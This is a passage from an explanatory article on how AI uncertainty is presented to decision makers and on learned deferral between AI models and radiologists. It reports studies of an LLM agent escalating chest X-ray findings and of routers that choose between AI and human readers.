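- **Information:** the prediction alone, or the prediction with the dropout spread.
- **Format:** the raw numbers, or a yes-or-no flag that marked a finding as having elevated risk.

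A logistic regression fitted on separate validation cases produced the flag. Its cut-off maximised the share of errors flagged plus the share of correct predictions left unflagged.

Given the raw prediction and dropout spread, the agent escalated 63% of the classifier's errors. Given a flag made from the same information, it escalated 79%, a gain of 16 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 18). A flag made from the prediction alone also helped, by 11 points, so much of the benefit came from the format and not from dropout.

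Hauke and colleagues called a finding unreliable if its dropout spread was above the median. Among unreliable findings, the share of confident misdiagnoses, where the agent accepted a wrong prediction, fell from 8.5% with raw numbers to 2.7% with the flag. The share changed little among reliable findings.

Much of this improvement came from more escalation. The agent escalated 84% of unreliable findings, up from 66%, and accepted the rest. If it had chosen the additional escalations at random, confident misdiagnoses would still have fallen to about 4%. The remaining drop, to 2.7%, came from better choices of which findings to escalate. The agent made about three additional escalations for each misdiagnosis it avoided. With eight findings per X-ray, half of them unreliable by definition, it escalated more than three unreliable findings per image on average. One second reading can settle several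 findings, but this would hardly save radiologists much work.

The agent's performance with the flag matched the best trade-off achievable with the score, which suggests it mostly followed the flag. A simple program that escalates every flagged finding might do as well.

The test used data from a single hospital and involved no clinicians. Hauke and colleagues read the decisions from the agent's output, and no doctor judged whether the proposed follow-up tests were sensible. GPT-5.1 had access to the correct grades when it wrote each case's request note, so the notes may have contained hints, although all four versions used the same notes. Newer models may make better use of raw numbers.

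Other tests also found that language models have trouble acting on their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found almost no change in how often models declined to answer, although their stated confidence was informative. A fixed rule applied to the same confidence would have avoided large losses. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), stating the penalties for errors and escalations changed agents' decisions only when the models reasoned at length first. Both results favour applying the cut-off in ordinary code.

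Agents also need the estimate early. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deferral is most valuable before the agent commits to a course of action, and can become less valuable as side effects accumulate. For example, a warning is of little use after the agent has deleted the wrong files.

### Choosing a format

| Format | Where it helped | Where it did harm or had no effect |
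|---|---|---|
| Probability | People relied on the model more when it was confident, and learned to correct scores that were too high or too low | No gain in accuracy when people knew no more than the model |
| Interval | None of these experiments tested one | People can mistake an interval around a risk for the range of possible outcomes |
| Prediction set | More accurate labels than with a fixed list of three; help on some images the model found hard | Distracted people when the model's first choice was right; long sets were no better than no help |
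| Yes-or-no flag | A software agent caught more errors | More escalations; no indication of how high the risk is |
| Withheld answer | Protected people from misleading labels on some very hard images | Removed useful help on others |

The experiments used different tasks and users, so the table can't establish a single best format. The choice depends more on what the user has to decide. Someone who weighs costs needs probabilities, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision maker to use a conformal set isn't well defined. In the earlier example, a patch with a 10% chance of cancer got the set "cyst or fibroadenoma". With the costs in the section on thresholds, a 10% chance is a reason to send the patch for review, but a radiologist who sees only the set wouldn't know about that risk.

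A flag already contains a decision about how much each kind of error matters. The cut-off in the chest X-ray study took no account of the harm from a missed finding or a needless CT scan. Two clinics that weigh these harms differently would need different flags from the same score, but each could apply its own threshold to a probability.

### Learning when to defer from the reader's record

An uncertainty score only describes the model, but whether deferral helps also depends on the reader. Learning to defer, also called "learned deferral", takes both into account. The developer collects cases with known outcomes and the reader's recorded answers, and trains a small model, called a router, to decide who should handle each new case. If $p_{\text{reader}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ are the chances that each is right on case $x$, and a reading costs a fraction $c$ as much as an error, the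 router should defer when

$$p_{\text{reader}}(x)-p_{\text{model}}(x)>c$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.05. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the reader 55%, the case should stay with the model, even though the model is uncertain. If the model has a 90% chance and the reader 98%, the reader should take the case. A cut-off on the model's uncertainty alone could wrongly send the first case to the reader and leave the second with the model.

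In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested this on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 findings. They also tested a version with a third option, in which the radiologist sees the AI's output before deciding. The readings with and without AI guidance had already been recorded, so the router only chose which answer to use.

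| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| Router choosing between the AI and unguided radiologists | 92.0% |
| Router that can also choose guided radiologists | 97.5% |

Ordinary learned deferral was no better than the AI alone. The router with three options deferred 38% of cases and made less than a third as many errors, but this result needs replication. The router reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, so it couldn't recognise a hard image and could only learn who is generally best at, say, fractures. All three readers averaged about 92%, so choosing among them by finding could reach 97.5% only if their strengths differed greatly. The AI and the unguided radiologists also had different strengths, yet choosing between them gained nothing, which Sun and colleagues suggest is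 because the two-option router overfitted.

When the test was repeated on two larger datasets, the three-option router reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for ordinary deferral. These datasets contain no readings with AI guidance, so a program simulated those readings and the AI's predictions.

The router also did not learn any individual radiologist's strengths. Up to ten radiologists had read the images in varying combinations, which left too few cases to train a router for each one. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the radiologists' answers into one artificial reader. Learning individual strengths would require many more cases per radiologist. If a radiologist gets 90 of 100 recorded cases of one finding right, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences a router would need to detect.

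Records also go out of date. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis does not cover missing reader annotations, changes in how experts behave, or limits on their availability. Hospitals face all three, and their radiologists gain experience, get tired and go on holiday. The router can also change how radiologists behave, since a radiologist who receives only the hardest cases no longer works under the conditions in which the hospital collected the record.
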